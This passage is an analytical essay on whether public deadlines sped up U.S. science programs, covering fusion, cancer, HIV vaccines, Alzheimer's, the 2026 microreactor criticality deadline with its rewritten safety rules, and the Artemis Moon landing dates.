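Apollo and the Human Genome Project had both money and a workable starting method when officials set their dates. Two other American programs each lacked one of these and missed their dates. Fusion research had promising machines and a deadline set by law, but Congress never funded the schedule. Cancer research got its money long before anyone knew how to cure most cancers.

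### A price for each date

Fusion joins light atoms into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and it must reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. Magnetic fusion machines hold this hot gas in place with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak.

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) estimated, for each of five levels of spending, when a demonstration power plant could start running.

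| Spending path | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 onward, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| Moderate growth | Early 2000s | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

On the three middle paths, going faster was slightly cheaper because the laboratories would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run at any speed, and finishing sooner would save years of those costs. Only the maximum effort, a crash program with many more test machines running in parallel, cost much more.

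The planners treated the date as a consequence of decisions others would make about need, priority and funding. They also took experimental results into account. On the aggressive path, disappointing physics results would delay the plant from 1998 to 2005, and very good ones would bring it forward to 1995. Poor results could therefore delay the plant roughly as much as dropping to the moderate budget.

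The Ford administration chose a slower pace. Officials then told Congress to expect a demonstration plant no earlier than 2005 to 2010, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000), a Congressional Research Service history. The committee in charge called the delay "unacceptable" and added money to the program.

### A law without a budget

Four years later, after a second oil shock, Congress tried to set the date by law. The Department of Energy objected that an early version of the bill was unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). GAO (1979) had also warned that fusion would not solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems. The final Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act called for a large engineering test machine by 1990 and the demonstration plant at the turn of the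 century. Congress included a finding that progress was "currently limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers".

That finding makes the law a useful test, because its sponsors had said the program lacked money and estimated how much it needed. They wanted funding to rise by 25 percent in both 1982 and 1983, and to reach twice its 1981 level within seven years. But President Carter lost the election a month after signing the act, and the Reagan administration asked for less. Congress appropriated $466 million for 1983, 24 percent below the act's figure, according to GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). In 1988 it appropriated $335 million instead of the $788 million envisioned in the act. After inflation, funding had fallen by more than a third since 1981.

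The shortfall against the 1976 plan was larger still. The table uses Rowberg's figures for appropriations, converted to 1978 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Plan for a plant in 1998 | Plan for a plant in the early 2000s | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $303 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | $322 million |
| 1986 | $794 million | $506 million | $231 million |
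| 1990 | $746 million | $613 million | $173 million |

From 1978 to 1990 the program received about $3.4 billion, compared with nearly $9 billion in the plan for 1998 and $5.8 billion in the slower plan.

The department abandoned the goal quickly. By April 1983, two and a half years after Carter signed the act, it no longer planned to build either the engineering machine or the demonstration plant. It wanted a single reactor between the two, whose design it would choose after 1988. It also still hadn't sent Congress the management plan that the act required by January 1982. In a new plan, the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) said that the year-2000 goal had guided the program in the past and that the need for fusion had become less urgent.

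The deadline did not attract money, although advocates of deadlines expect a date to do so. Funding grew more than sixfold after inflation between 1971 and 1978, when energy shortages alarmed Congress and no law set a date. After the law passed, funding rose at most 8 percent above its 1981 level before falling. The price of oil seems to have mattered far more than the deadline. An advocate could reply that the act was a weak promise, because it left funding to annual bills and few voters had heard of it, so a president who ignored it risked little.

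Congress was probably too confident that money was the only obstacle. The department hoped that its main tokamak, at Princeton, would reach breakeven in 1986, producing as much fusion power as the machine used to heat the gas. The department built the machine, but it never broke even. By 1999 the best result anywhere was about 60 percent of breakeven, and Rowberg estimated that a working power plant would need more than ten times breakeven. Europe and Japan were spending considerably more than the United States by then, and they had no demonstration plant either. With full funding the United States would presumably have built the engineering machine and learned a great deal from it. That could have brought fusion power closer without delivering it by 2000.

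### Later fusion dates

The official U.S. target date for fusion power kept changing. In its budget request for 1996, the Department of Energy gave dates of about 2025 for the demonstration plant and about 2040 for a commercial one, and warned that tight budgets might delay both. Congress then cut fusion funding by about a third in a single year, and by 2000 the department had no target date.

ITER, an experimental tokamak in southern France with a much larger budget, has had similar trouble. The European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, South Korea and India are building it to produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the gas, though it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to switch the machine on in 2016. They later moved the date to 2019, then to 2025, and in 2024 they moved it to 2034.

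Part of the last jump came from a change of milestone. ITER (2024) described the old 2025 target as a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, and replaced it with the start of real research on a more complete machine. Full magnetic energy slipped by only three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the use of deuterium and tritium together slipped by four, from 2035 to 2039. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reported that managers expected the delay to cost an extra €5 billion. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reported that ITER's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted planning had been "too optimistic".

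Assembly has since gone well. ITER installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported in late November that the seventh was in place and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. This is good news for the new schedule, but that schedule is easier to beat than the old one because it was drawn up after a decade of missed dates.

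Several governments now have fusion targets of their own.

| Program | Target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Demonstrate commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s | Roadmap published in June, with no funding commitment |
| United Kingdom (STEP) | Prototype power plant running by 2040 | Contracts worth £138 million out to tender |
| China (BEST) | Finish an experimental tokamak in 2027 and generate some electricity by about 2030 | Under construction |

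More than 800 scientists and engineers helped to write the strategy that set the American target. In July the White House made the target one of the administration's national missions, in a budget memorandum attached to a report by its science adviser, Kratsios (2026), in *Science*. The White House told agencies in the memorandum to support the missions within "available resources". According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap*, the roadmap committed the department to no specific funding, and its timelines depended on future appropriations and private partners. Marshall (2026) reported in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the administration had asked Congress to cut fusion spending by roughly $40 million for the coming year.

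So far this looks much like 1980. The main difference is private investment, with more than $10 billion put into fusion companies. Congress appropriated about $9 billion for magnetic fusion between 1951 and 2000, or $15.8 billion in 2000 dollars. Federal support for individual companies is small by comparison. *Denver-Based Fusion Group Receives $30.5-Million Award from DOE* (Proctor, 2026) reports one such award, made to Xcimer in October. Some companies have also promised earlier dates than the government. In 2023, Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. If a company succeeds by 2035, the government will have met its target, but the company's own schedule and investors will explain the success better than the target does.

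Britain's program has steadier public funding and is now hiring engineering partners. *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (nuclear-news, 2026) lists five jobs covered by the new contracts, including the fuel cycle and the blanket, which surrounds the hot gas and must breed the reactor's tritium. Nobody has run a full breeding blanket in a fusion reactor, so Britain has set a date for a plant that depends on an untested part, as Congress did in 1980.

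### The war on cancer

On December 9, 1969, a citizens' committee backed by the philanthropist Mary Lasker took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Nixon that he could cure cancer. It argued that a cure was close, that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing, and that 1976, the nation's 200th birthday, would be a good date. A resolution in the House of Representatives the next year also called for conquering cancer by 1976.

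Some scientists thought the comparison with Apollo was wrong. Before the program began, the biologist Sol Spiegelman made the skeptics' point about readiness, saying that an all-out effort to cure cancer would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Nixon avoided naming a year when he signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, but the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1976.

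Officials later set dates. The table compares each goal with the age-adjusted cancer death rate, in deaths per 100,000 people. The adjustment removes the effect of an aging population.

| Goal | Death rate at the start | Death rate afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 advertisement: conquer cancer by 1976 | 199 (1970) | About 200 (1976) |
| 1986, National Cancer Institute: halve the 1980 rate by 2000 | 208 (1980) | 200 (2000) |
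| 2003, National Cancer Institute: eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | 190 (2003) | 159 (2015) |
| 2022, President Biden: cut the rate by at least half in 25 years | 142 (2022) | 142 (2023) |

The goal for 2000 depended heavily on things the institute did not control, so it could do its own work well and still miss the goal. Its planners wanted the share of adults who smoked to fall from 34 percent in 1983 to 15 percent or less by 2000, but about 23 percent still smoked that year. The planners also counted on more screening, better diets and wider use of the best treatments.

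The 2015 goal was much less realistic. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the institute's director, explained that he expected to turn cancer into a disease people could live with, not to eliminate it. Even so, nearly 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. Von Eschenbach had left the institute years earlier, and his successors had stopped promoting the goal.

Biden's goal, which runs to 2047, is the only one of the four that fully counts as a public deadline. Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7 percent a year. Between 2015 and 2023 the rate fell by about 1.4 percent a year. At that pace it would be down by 29 percent in 2047, so it has to fall about twice as fast as it has recently. As with fusion in 1980, the goal started with little money. Biden announced no new funding with it, and the extra cancer research funding that Congress had approved in 2016 ran out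 in 2023.

### What the cancer money bought

The cancer death rate rose for two decades after Nixon signed the act, peaking at about 215 in 1991. In *Progress against Cancer?* (1986), John Bailar and Elaine Smith called 35 years of work focused mostly on treatment "a qualified failure" and argued for moving effort into prevention. The death rate later fell by about a third from its peak, to 142 in 2023.

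Much of that fall comes from people quitting smoking or never starting. Lung cancer deaths follow smoking by two or three decades. The share of American adults who smoked started to drop in the mid-1960s, and lung cancer deaths among men peaked around 1990. In a 2006 paper on how less smoking affected cancer death rates, Michael Thun and Ahmedin Jemal attributed about 40 percent of the fall among men between 1991 and 2003 to lower lung cancer deaths.

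Katrina Goddard and colleagues made a broader estimate in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts* (2024). Using models, they estimated that progress in prevention, screening and treatment averted 5.94 million deaths from lung, breast, colorectal, prostate and cervical cancer between 1975 and 2020. Reduced smoking accounted for 3.45 million of these (58 percent), and better treatment for about a fifth. The shares varied considerably by cancer, and treatment accounted for about three quarters of the averted breast cancer deaths.

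The study leaves out leukemia, lymphoma and childhood cancers, where treatment has improved most, so the share of all progress due to reduced smoking is probably somewhat below 58 percent. That share is still very large, and little of it came from the war on cancer. The Surgeon General warned about smoking in 1964, and Nixon signed the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising in 1970, more than a year before the National Cancer Act. Later cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws caused much of the further decline in smoking.

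The research money still produced important results, some of which took decades. Death rates from childhood cancer have fallen by about 70 percent since 1970. Doctors can now cure most testicular cancers, even after they have spread. In 1976, federally funded scientists discovered that the genes behind some cancers are altered versions of normal ones, which eventually led to drugs aimed at those genes. In 2006, regulators approved a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancers, which researchers at the National Cancer Institute had helped develop in its early stages. In *Let's cure cancer*, Pethokoukis (2026) puts the cost of the war on cancer at $500 billion or more and considers the return substantial and underappreciated.

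He may well be right, but the return did not come on the promised schedule, and it often came from unexpected places. In the early 1970s the institute was spending heavily to find viruses that cause human cancer, hoping to make vaccines against them, but it found very few. The methods it developed for studying retroviruses, however, helped scientists identify HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in the early 1980s. The program trained people and produced knowledge but did not deliver the promised cure, which fits what skeptics expect when money comes before the science is ready.

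### An AIDS vaccine by 2007

In May 1997 President Clinton told graduates at Morgan State University that the country should develop an AIDS vaccine within ten years, and compared the goal with Kennedy's goal of a moon landing. He acknowledged that success was not guaranteed. The government created a Vaccine Research Center at NIH, and spending on HIV vaccines rose several-fold over the decade.

In September 2007, four months after the date, researchers stopped the trial of the leading candidate, made by Merck. The vaccine didn't protect people, and some vaccinated men appeared more likely to catch the virus. In 2009 a trial in Thailand found that a vaccine combination lowered infections by about 31 percent, too little for general use. Later trials in Africa and the Americas failed, and no country has licensed an HIV vaccine.

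HIV was a much harder target than those earlier vaccine makers had faced. It mutates very quickly and hides its genes inside the body's own cells. Vaccines usually produce an immune response like that of people who have recovered from an infection, but almost nobody recovers from HIV without treatment. Clinton's deadline couldn't change that, and his extra money mostly paid for research that showed how hard the problem was.

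HIV prevention improved anyway. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 young women who got lenacapavir injections every six months became infected. American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025. By Clinton's wording, the country missed its goal by at least 19 years. Had the goal been a long-lasting injection to prevent HIV, the country would have met it more than 14 years late, in December 2021, when regulators approved cabotegravir, an earlier drug given every two months. The vaccine center also proved useful in an emergency that nobody had planned for, when its scientists helped Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine.

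### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

In 2012 the Obama administration adopted the goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025, as part of a national plan that Congress had required the year before. Of the missed goals, this one gives the best evidence that setting a date can bring in money.

NIH spent about $450 million on Alzheimer's research in 2011 and about $3.8 billion on Alzheimer's and related dementias in 2024. Some of the growth comes from counting more diseases, but most of it is real. The 2025 deadline seems to have helped. Under a 2014 law, NIH has had to send Congress a yearly estimate of what it would need to meet the deadline, which was previously required only for cancer and AIDS. Advocacy groups used the estimates to press for increases, and Congress approved them under Obama, Trump and Biden, so the promise outlasted the president who made it, unlike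 the fusion promise.

Here too, it is uncertain how much funding would have grown without a target date. An aging population and an effective lobby might have won an increase anyway, though perhaps not an eightfold one.

The treatments that arrived fall well short of the goal. Regulators gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. Both clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27 percent over 18 months, or less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Doctors disagree about whether patients notice a difference that small, and both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Neither drug stops the disease, and no treatment has been shown to prevent it. An official could declare success by pointing to the first drugs that slow Alzheimer's, but only by using "effectively treat"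 to mean much less than most people took it to mean in 2012.

In 2024, although the national plan was about to miss its deadline, Congress extended the law behind it to 2035.

### What the misses had in common

Of these programs, only fusion had a route to its goal when officials chose the date. That 1976 plan depended on money the planners didn't control and on experiments that hadn't been done yet. Von Eschenbach and Clinton set dates for outcomes that scientists didn't know how to reach. Apollo's advantage in 1961 was that engineers could already list the steps.

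The presidents who set these deadlines also left office years before the deadlines arrived. Carter's fell 19 years after he left office, Clinton's six and Obama's eight. Biden's is in 2047. Audience costs therefore put little pressure on them. Alzheimer's research kept its funding because an organized group outside government asked for it every year and could use the deadline as an argument.

The deadlines for fusion, cancer, HIV and Alzheimer's all seem to have had little effect on how fast the science moved. The fusion date failed to attract money. Cancer and HIV had both money and a date, but these couldn't quickly supply the missing knowledge. The Alzheimer's date attracted money, but the result remained far away.

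### Whether the misses did lasting harm

Of these programs, fusion is the most likely to have suffered lasting harm from a missed date. Rowberg thinks the program reached a turning point in the 1980s, as people increasingly realized that a commercial plant was decades away. Congress stopped naming target dates, pushed the program toward basic science, and cut its budget. A promise of fusion by 2000 probably made a realistic estimate of 40 or 50 years look like failure. But cheap oil and concern about the federal deficit would have hurt the program anyway, and Congress continued to endorse its long-term aim. To keep support through long projects, Rowberg advised setting clear and conservative timetables.

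The other programs faced few visible consequences for missing their dates. The National Cancer Institute now gets about $7 billion a year, and the missed goals of 1976, 2000 and 2015 did not obviously prevent this. Patients and families who believed the promises may have suffered more, but nobody has measured it.

A deadline can also do harm by forcing a choice too early. In the early 1960s Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to save money and speed up progress by picking the best of its five fusion designs. The commission refused because it thought it was too soon to choose. A few years later, Soviet results made the tokamak, a design from outside the American program, the leading approach in the world. Settling arguments early, which advocates count as a benefit of deadlines, would have been a mistake here. Critics of Alzheimer's research similarly complain that funders backed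 the amyloid theory for too long at the expense of other ideas. They may be right, but the theory was dominant well before 2012, so the 2025 date can't have caused it.

Sudden growth in funding may do more damage than a broken promise, as the slump after the NIH doubling suggests. A study of federal budgets described in Issues in Science and Technology found that such surges generally fade and agencies return to their earlier growth path. Alzheimer's research could face the same problem, because its budget has grown slowly since 2022 after several years of very large increases. If that funding stalls, much of the harm will fall on scientists who entered the field because of the 2025 goal.

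## Two tests since 2025: test reactors and the return to the Moon

Since 2025, President Trump has set two public deadlines that fall within his own term, unlike those for fusion, HIV and Alzheimer's disease, so he would still be in office to take the blame for a miss. The deadline for test reactors passed on July 4, 2026, and the one for a Moon landing is the end of 2028. Engineers already knew how to do almost everything the reactor deadline required, while the Moon landing depends on a lander that two companies are still developing.

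### What the four reactors did

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. A reactor is critical when each split causes, on average, exactly one more, so the chain reaction keeps itself going. This can happen at almost any power level. The four reactors that met Trump's deadline became critical at zero power, meaning they released almost no energy. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) lists all four.

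| Company and reactor | Critical in 2026 | Planned next step |
|---|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | Early June | Produce electricity in 2027 with a new reactor, Mark-1 |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | Mid-June | Run the same reactor at power |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | June 30 | Test in phases up to full power |
| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | July 4, at 12:20 a.m. | Produce electricity in 2027 with a second reactor |

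*Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel 2026) quotes John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, on the first of these tests: "This is not electricity generation." Mark-0 had no equipment for removing heat or turning it into power (Nuclear News 2026). Kincer and Houghtalen, who admire the program, concede that physicists first achieved criticality in 1942 with a pile of bricks, and that it is many steps away from selling power.

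The tests were still useful because they let each company check its predictions about the core, try out its controls and find suppliers for parts that nobody had ordered in decades. But they could not show whether a reactor can get rid of its heat or how its materials behave when hot.

Trump's order required only criticality, so officials did not narrow the goal afterward. But the deadline may have changed what one company built. Aalo broke ground on a sodium-cooled reactor called Aalo-X in late summer 2025. The reactor that went critical was a separate one, its Critical Test Reactor. Aalo says it took less than eight months from groundbreaking, so work on it can't have started before November. The Department of Energy reported the result under the name Aalo-X. The test reactor has a full-scale core, so its results should carry over to later machines. Without the deadline, though, Aalo might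 have gone straight to the reactor that makes power.

People also disagreed about which tests counted toward the goal. In November 2025 Valar ran a small test core, modeled on part of its reactor, at a government site in Nevada. Los Alamos National Laboratory supplied many of the components, according to Nuclear News' *Valar achieves cold criticality at LANL* (2025). Breakthrough Institute's *Valar Atomics Achieves First Criticality in DOE Pilot Program* (2025) quotes the institute's nuclear director as saying that the test met the order's goal, but the department did not include it among the four.

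It did include Deployable's Unity, which was outside Trump's pilot program. Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) therefore said on July 1 that the country had met the spirit of the order but perhaps not yet its letter. Aalo settled the question on July 4.

### How much time the order saved

The goal did not look easy beforehand. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in November 2025 that he expected one or two reactors to go critical in time, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July*. By February he expected three, and in March one of his deputies told senators to expect three or four. Under the order, only reactors in the pilot program counted, and the third of these went critical twenty minutes into the last day. A fourth, from the company Oklo, followed on August 5.

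The best baseline schedule comes from Radiant, which missed the presidential deadline. In November 2024, six months before the order, the Department of Energy's *Radiant Completes Study for First Kaleidos Microreactor Experiment* (2024) put the company's test at "as early as mid-2026". Radiant's fuel reached Idaho only on July 1, and its reactor left California in mid-August for what Radiant (2026) called the industry's only full-power, full-scale test. Radiant had therefore expected to run a reactor in mid-2026 before there was a presidential deadline, and the deadline did not make it faster.

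The baselines for the four that succeeded are harder to establish. Antares's chief executive said in June that his company had promised criticality in 2026, electricity in 2027 and power for the military in 2028, and had met the first promise "on the schedule we set". He also credited the president's timeline, and Antares (2026) does not give the date of those promises.

Deployable is the strongest evidence that the order saved time. It reached criticality about 150 days after starting the project, so it began around the end of January 2026, eight months after Trump signed the order. It needed a route to approval that had not existed before. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, says that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction begins. Five months is very fast even for a zero-power machine, which is simpler than most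 research reactors.

The government did not pay for this speed directly. At a June 2025 briefing for companies, an official stressed that the program was "not a funding opportunity". The program beat expectations without a budget increase, which seems to support the case for deadlines, but private investors were already putting in billions of dollars, partly because technology companies want electricity for data centers. Antares had raised more than $140 million. Valar raised $130 million shortly before its Nevada test and, according to Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026), had raised another $1 billion by August 2026. A kept promise may have helped attract that later money, though demand for power would have attracted much of it anyway.

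The companies also received permission, which mattered as much to them as money. The department offered them faster approval than they could get from the usual regulator, sites at its laboratories and, for Antares, scarce enriched fuel. Idaho National Laboratory finished its new microreactor test building almost a year early to support Trump's orders. The deadline probably influenced officials more than engineers. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told the companies that officials would do whatever it took to keep the government from stopping them before July 4.

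It is too early to tell whether any of this will bring commercial power sooner. Patel (2026), in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*, reported in late October that the department was still reviewing the reactor Antares plans to use to produce electricity. Aalo plans 10 megawatts in 2027, which is the next date an outsider can easily check.

### What the department took out of its safety rules

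American companies normally need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor. Congress made the NRC independent in 1975, partly because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. The Energy Department kept the right to regulate its own research and weapons reactors, and Trump's order extended that right to commercial test reactors, including some outside the department's laboratories.

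Oklo's history shows how much this changed. The NRC rejected the company's application in 2022, citing gaps in its account of possible accidents, and Oklo never resubmitted it. In 2025 the department accepted three Oklo reactors into the pilot program, including a test version of the rejected design. Wright had sat on Oklo's board until he became energy secretary. Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* reports Oklo's response that it had won its places in an open competition and had continued its safety analyses throughout.

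Department staff then rewrote the internal rules, known as orders, for these reactors. The law lets them do so without public comment, and they sent the new versions to the companies without publishing them. Brumfiel (2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*) obtained more than a dozen of the orders for NPR and found that staff had cut over 750 pages, about two thirds of the total.

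| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep doses as far below the legal limit as is reasonably achievable | Principle removed |
| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each one | Requirement removed |
| Protecting water supplies | Use the best available technology | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
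| Security | Seven directives, more than 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |

The new orders also raised the radiation dose a worker can receive before the department must open an accident investigation.

Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said of the program that "this is how to have an accident". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists worried most about security, because some of the new designs use more highly enriched uranium, which thieves might want. Huff thinks that operators have applied the rule on radiation doses too strictly and that it deserves another look, but she wanted the public to discuss the weaker environmental rules first. Christopher Hanson, another former NRC chairman, doubted that cutting the rules would save time, since detailed rules tell companies how to comply.

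The department said safety was its top priority and that about 30 of its experts, plus a dozen on loan from the NRC, were reviewing the designs. After Brumfiel's report, it described the early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining standards, though the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved". In February 2026 the department told NPR that the orders were now public, in response to a freedom of information request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

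Some of these changes fit the definition of safety neglect, since officials removed protective requirements to finish sooner. But a company can keep a safety engineer the rules no longer require, and no outsider has published a comparison of what the companies actually did. The department also kept a four-phase review, and ExchangeMonitor's *Antares receives DOE approval for pilot reactor safety analysis* (2026) describes Antares entering the last phase in April.

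Cost was also a motive. Wright's memo ending the rule on radiation doses cited the economic burden on the industry, which had complained for years about the cost of guards and shielding. Shorter rules on guards save money over a plant's lifetime but probably save little time before a first test. The deadline seems to have given officials a reason to quickly make changes that many companies already wanted.

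No accident at these reactors has come to light, but that is weak evidence about how safe the rules are. If the rules were so poor that each startup carried a 1 in 20 chance of a serious accident, there would still be a 77 percent chance of five startups without one. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 99.5 percent. An accident-free summer is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the good rules as under the poor ones. Zero-power tests are also far less dangerous than normal operation, because a reactor that releases almost no energy builds up very little radioactive waste. Supporters argue that even at full power, reactors this small could not cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Lyman replies that a small release could still harm people if companies build near towns without emergency plans.

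The larger risk may come later, with commercial reactors. The two agencies have agreed that the NRC will create a faster route to approval for commercial designs the department has already tested. The NRC says it will "build on that work, not repeat it", provided the analysis is sound. Macfarlane thinks the NRC must do its own analysis, because any mistake in a hurried review could be repeated in dozens or hundreds of commercial reactors.

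### From 2028 to 2024 and back

The Moon program has had a deadline for longer. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts within five years. The agency had been planning for 2028, which Pence said was not good enough.

| When NASA or the White House set it | Target for the landing |
|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest |
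| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| December 2025 | 2028 |

To meet the 2024 date, NASA asked for more than $3 billion for landers in fiscal year 2021, but Congress gave it $850 million. NASA had hoped to hire two companies to develop landers side by side, as a crash program would, but in April 2021 it chose only SpaceX. It added Blue Origin two years later.

Compared with the plan Pence rejected, a 2028 landing would save no time, and a later one would be a delay. This comparison is a little unfair to his deadline, because NASA's 2028 plan was probably too optimistic, and without the push the agency might have hired lander companies even later. Still, seven years after the speech, nobody can identify any time the deadline has saved.

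Trump's order of December 2025 set a date but had a similar weakness. Earlier that year his administration had proposed cutting NASA's budget by about a quarter, from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion. Most of the cut would have fallen on science, and the request for human exploration rose slightly. But the plan would also have retired NASA's Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, and its crew capsule, Orion, after the first landing. Congress refused most of the cuts and in January 2026 gave the agency about $24.4 billion.

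### An extra test flight

In April 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and back, the first crew to go there since 1972. NASA had originally planned to land people on the Moon on the next mission, Artemis III. On that same mission, Orion would have docked with a lander for the first time, in lunar orbit, nearly 400,000 kilometers from Earth. In February 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman changed Artemis III to a rehearsal in Earth orbit in 2027 and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028.

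The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, had pressed for a change like this. It has warned NASA about schedule pressure since the agency was aiming for a 2024 landing. In September 2025 its members said that SpaceX's lander could be years late for a 2027 landing, and in its February 2026 report the panel urged NASA to rethink Artemis III because the mission combined so many untried steps. Isaacman added a test flight, whereas Apollo's managers had dropped test flights to hold their date. This is good evidence that a public deadline does not always lead managers to cut testing, though he had time for the extra flight partly because the White House had accepted a 2028 landing.

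CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, welcomed the rehearsal but found that it did nothing to get the landers built sooner. Before SpaceX's lander can leave for the Moon, several tanker flights have to refuel it in orbit with extremely cold propellant. SpaceX had planned to test this in 2025, but by April 2026 it had neither done so nor sent a lander to the Moon without a crew. Only one company, Axiom, is making the spacesuits.

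The rehearsal needs at least one lander in 2027, a year earlier than NASA previously needed one. NASA has only one place to assemble its Moon rocket, so if a finished rocket had to wait for a late lander, the agency couldn't assemble the next one. CSIS calculates that each day of waiting would delay the landing by a day.

By September, Artemis III was about three months behind, and a launch in summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario", Isaacman told employees, according to *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (Sauers, 2026). A summer launch would leave room for two landing attempts in 2028. In October, NASA said it would choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers only when testing made the choice obvious, according to CBS News. Ingrassia (2026), in *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia*, reported that the rehearsal is now meant to test docking among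 three spacecraft before NASA approves the landing crew's trip.

The date has also led managers to drop other work, as advocates of deadlines predict. Blue Origin paused its short passenger flights to the edge of space to concentrate on its lander. NASA canceled a new upper stage for its rocket and paused Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. Pausing Gateway was expensive because NASA had already awarded about $4.4 billion in contracts for it, and Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had spent money on their own parts.

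### China's 2030 goal

In May 2023 China's crewed space agency said it would land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. Its plan is simpler than NASA's. One rocket launches the crew, another launches the lander, and the two spacecraft meet in lunar orbit, with no refueling on the way. In 2025 China tested the lander on the ground, and in February 2026 it flew an early version of the rocket with the crew capsule to practice an emergency escape.

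China's goal can't explain the first American date, because Pence spoke four years before China announced it. American leaders do cite China constantly, and Pence mentioned the Chinese robot that had landed on the far side of the Moon that January. But both American dates also fit Trump's time in office. Had he won in 2020, 2024 would have been his last full year as president, and 2028 will be the last full year of his current term. A president who wanted to be in office for the landing would have picked the same years even without a rival.

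China's goal seems to have had more effect on how NASA runs the program, because a rival with a believable schedule made it harder to wait for one company's design. In October 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, said that SpaceX was behind schedule and that he would open its contract to competitors because the United States was in a race with China. The next month NASA asked both SpaceX and Blue Origin how they could go faster.

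There is no clear sign that American deadlines have affected China's program. China has kept its public goal of "before 2030" while the American target has moved from 2025 to 2026, 2027 and 2028, and it did not announce an earlier date after Trump's order. China may be following its own plan, though it could also see the Americans slipping and feel no need to hurry. It might have an earlier internal date, as NASA did during Apollo, and outsiders would not know.

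### Any three of ten, or every part at once

The two goals differ in size and in how they can fail. The reactor program had ten companies and needed three successes. If each company had only a 35 percent chance of being ready, independent of the others, the program would still have had about a 74 percent chance of meeting its goal. The Moon landing needs a lander, suits, a successful rehearsal and a second rocket, all on time. Even if each had an independent 80 percent chance, NASA would have only a 41 percent chance of landing in 2028. Having two lander companies improves the odds for only one of the four parts.

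These numbers are invented, but they show why a date can look effective in one program and useless in another, even if it motivates people equally in both. The number of projects that could meet a date also affects how much pressure it puts on managers. Radiant and Oklo missed July 4, and few people noticed, because other companies had met it. Either company could take another month without embarrassing the president. NASA has no other mission that could meet the date if one runs late, so an engineer there who asks for another month may be asking for the whole program to miss its date.

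## How rival states answered announced goals

Outsiders can't see China's internal plans for the Moon, but older cases are easier to judge because some of the records are now open. Four of these cases are Apollo, President Reagan's 1983 call for missile defenses, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and the Chinese industrial plan Made in China 2025. In each, another government had to decide whether an announced goal was a real threat and how to respond.

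### The Soviet Union and Apollo

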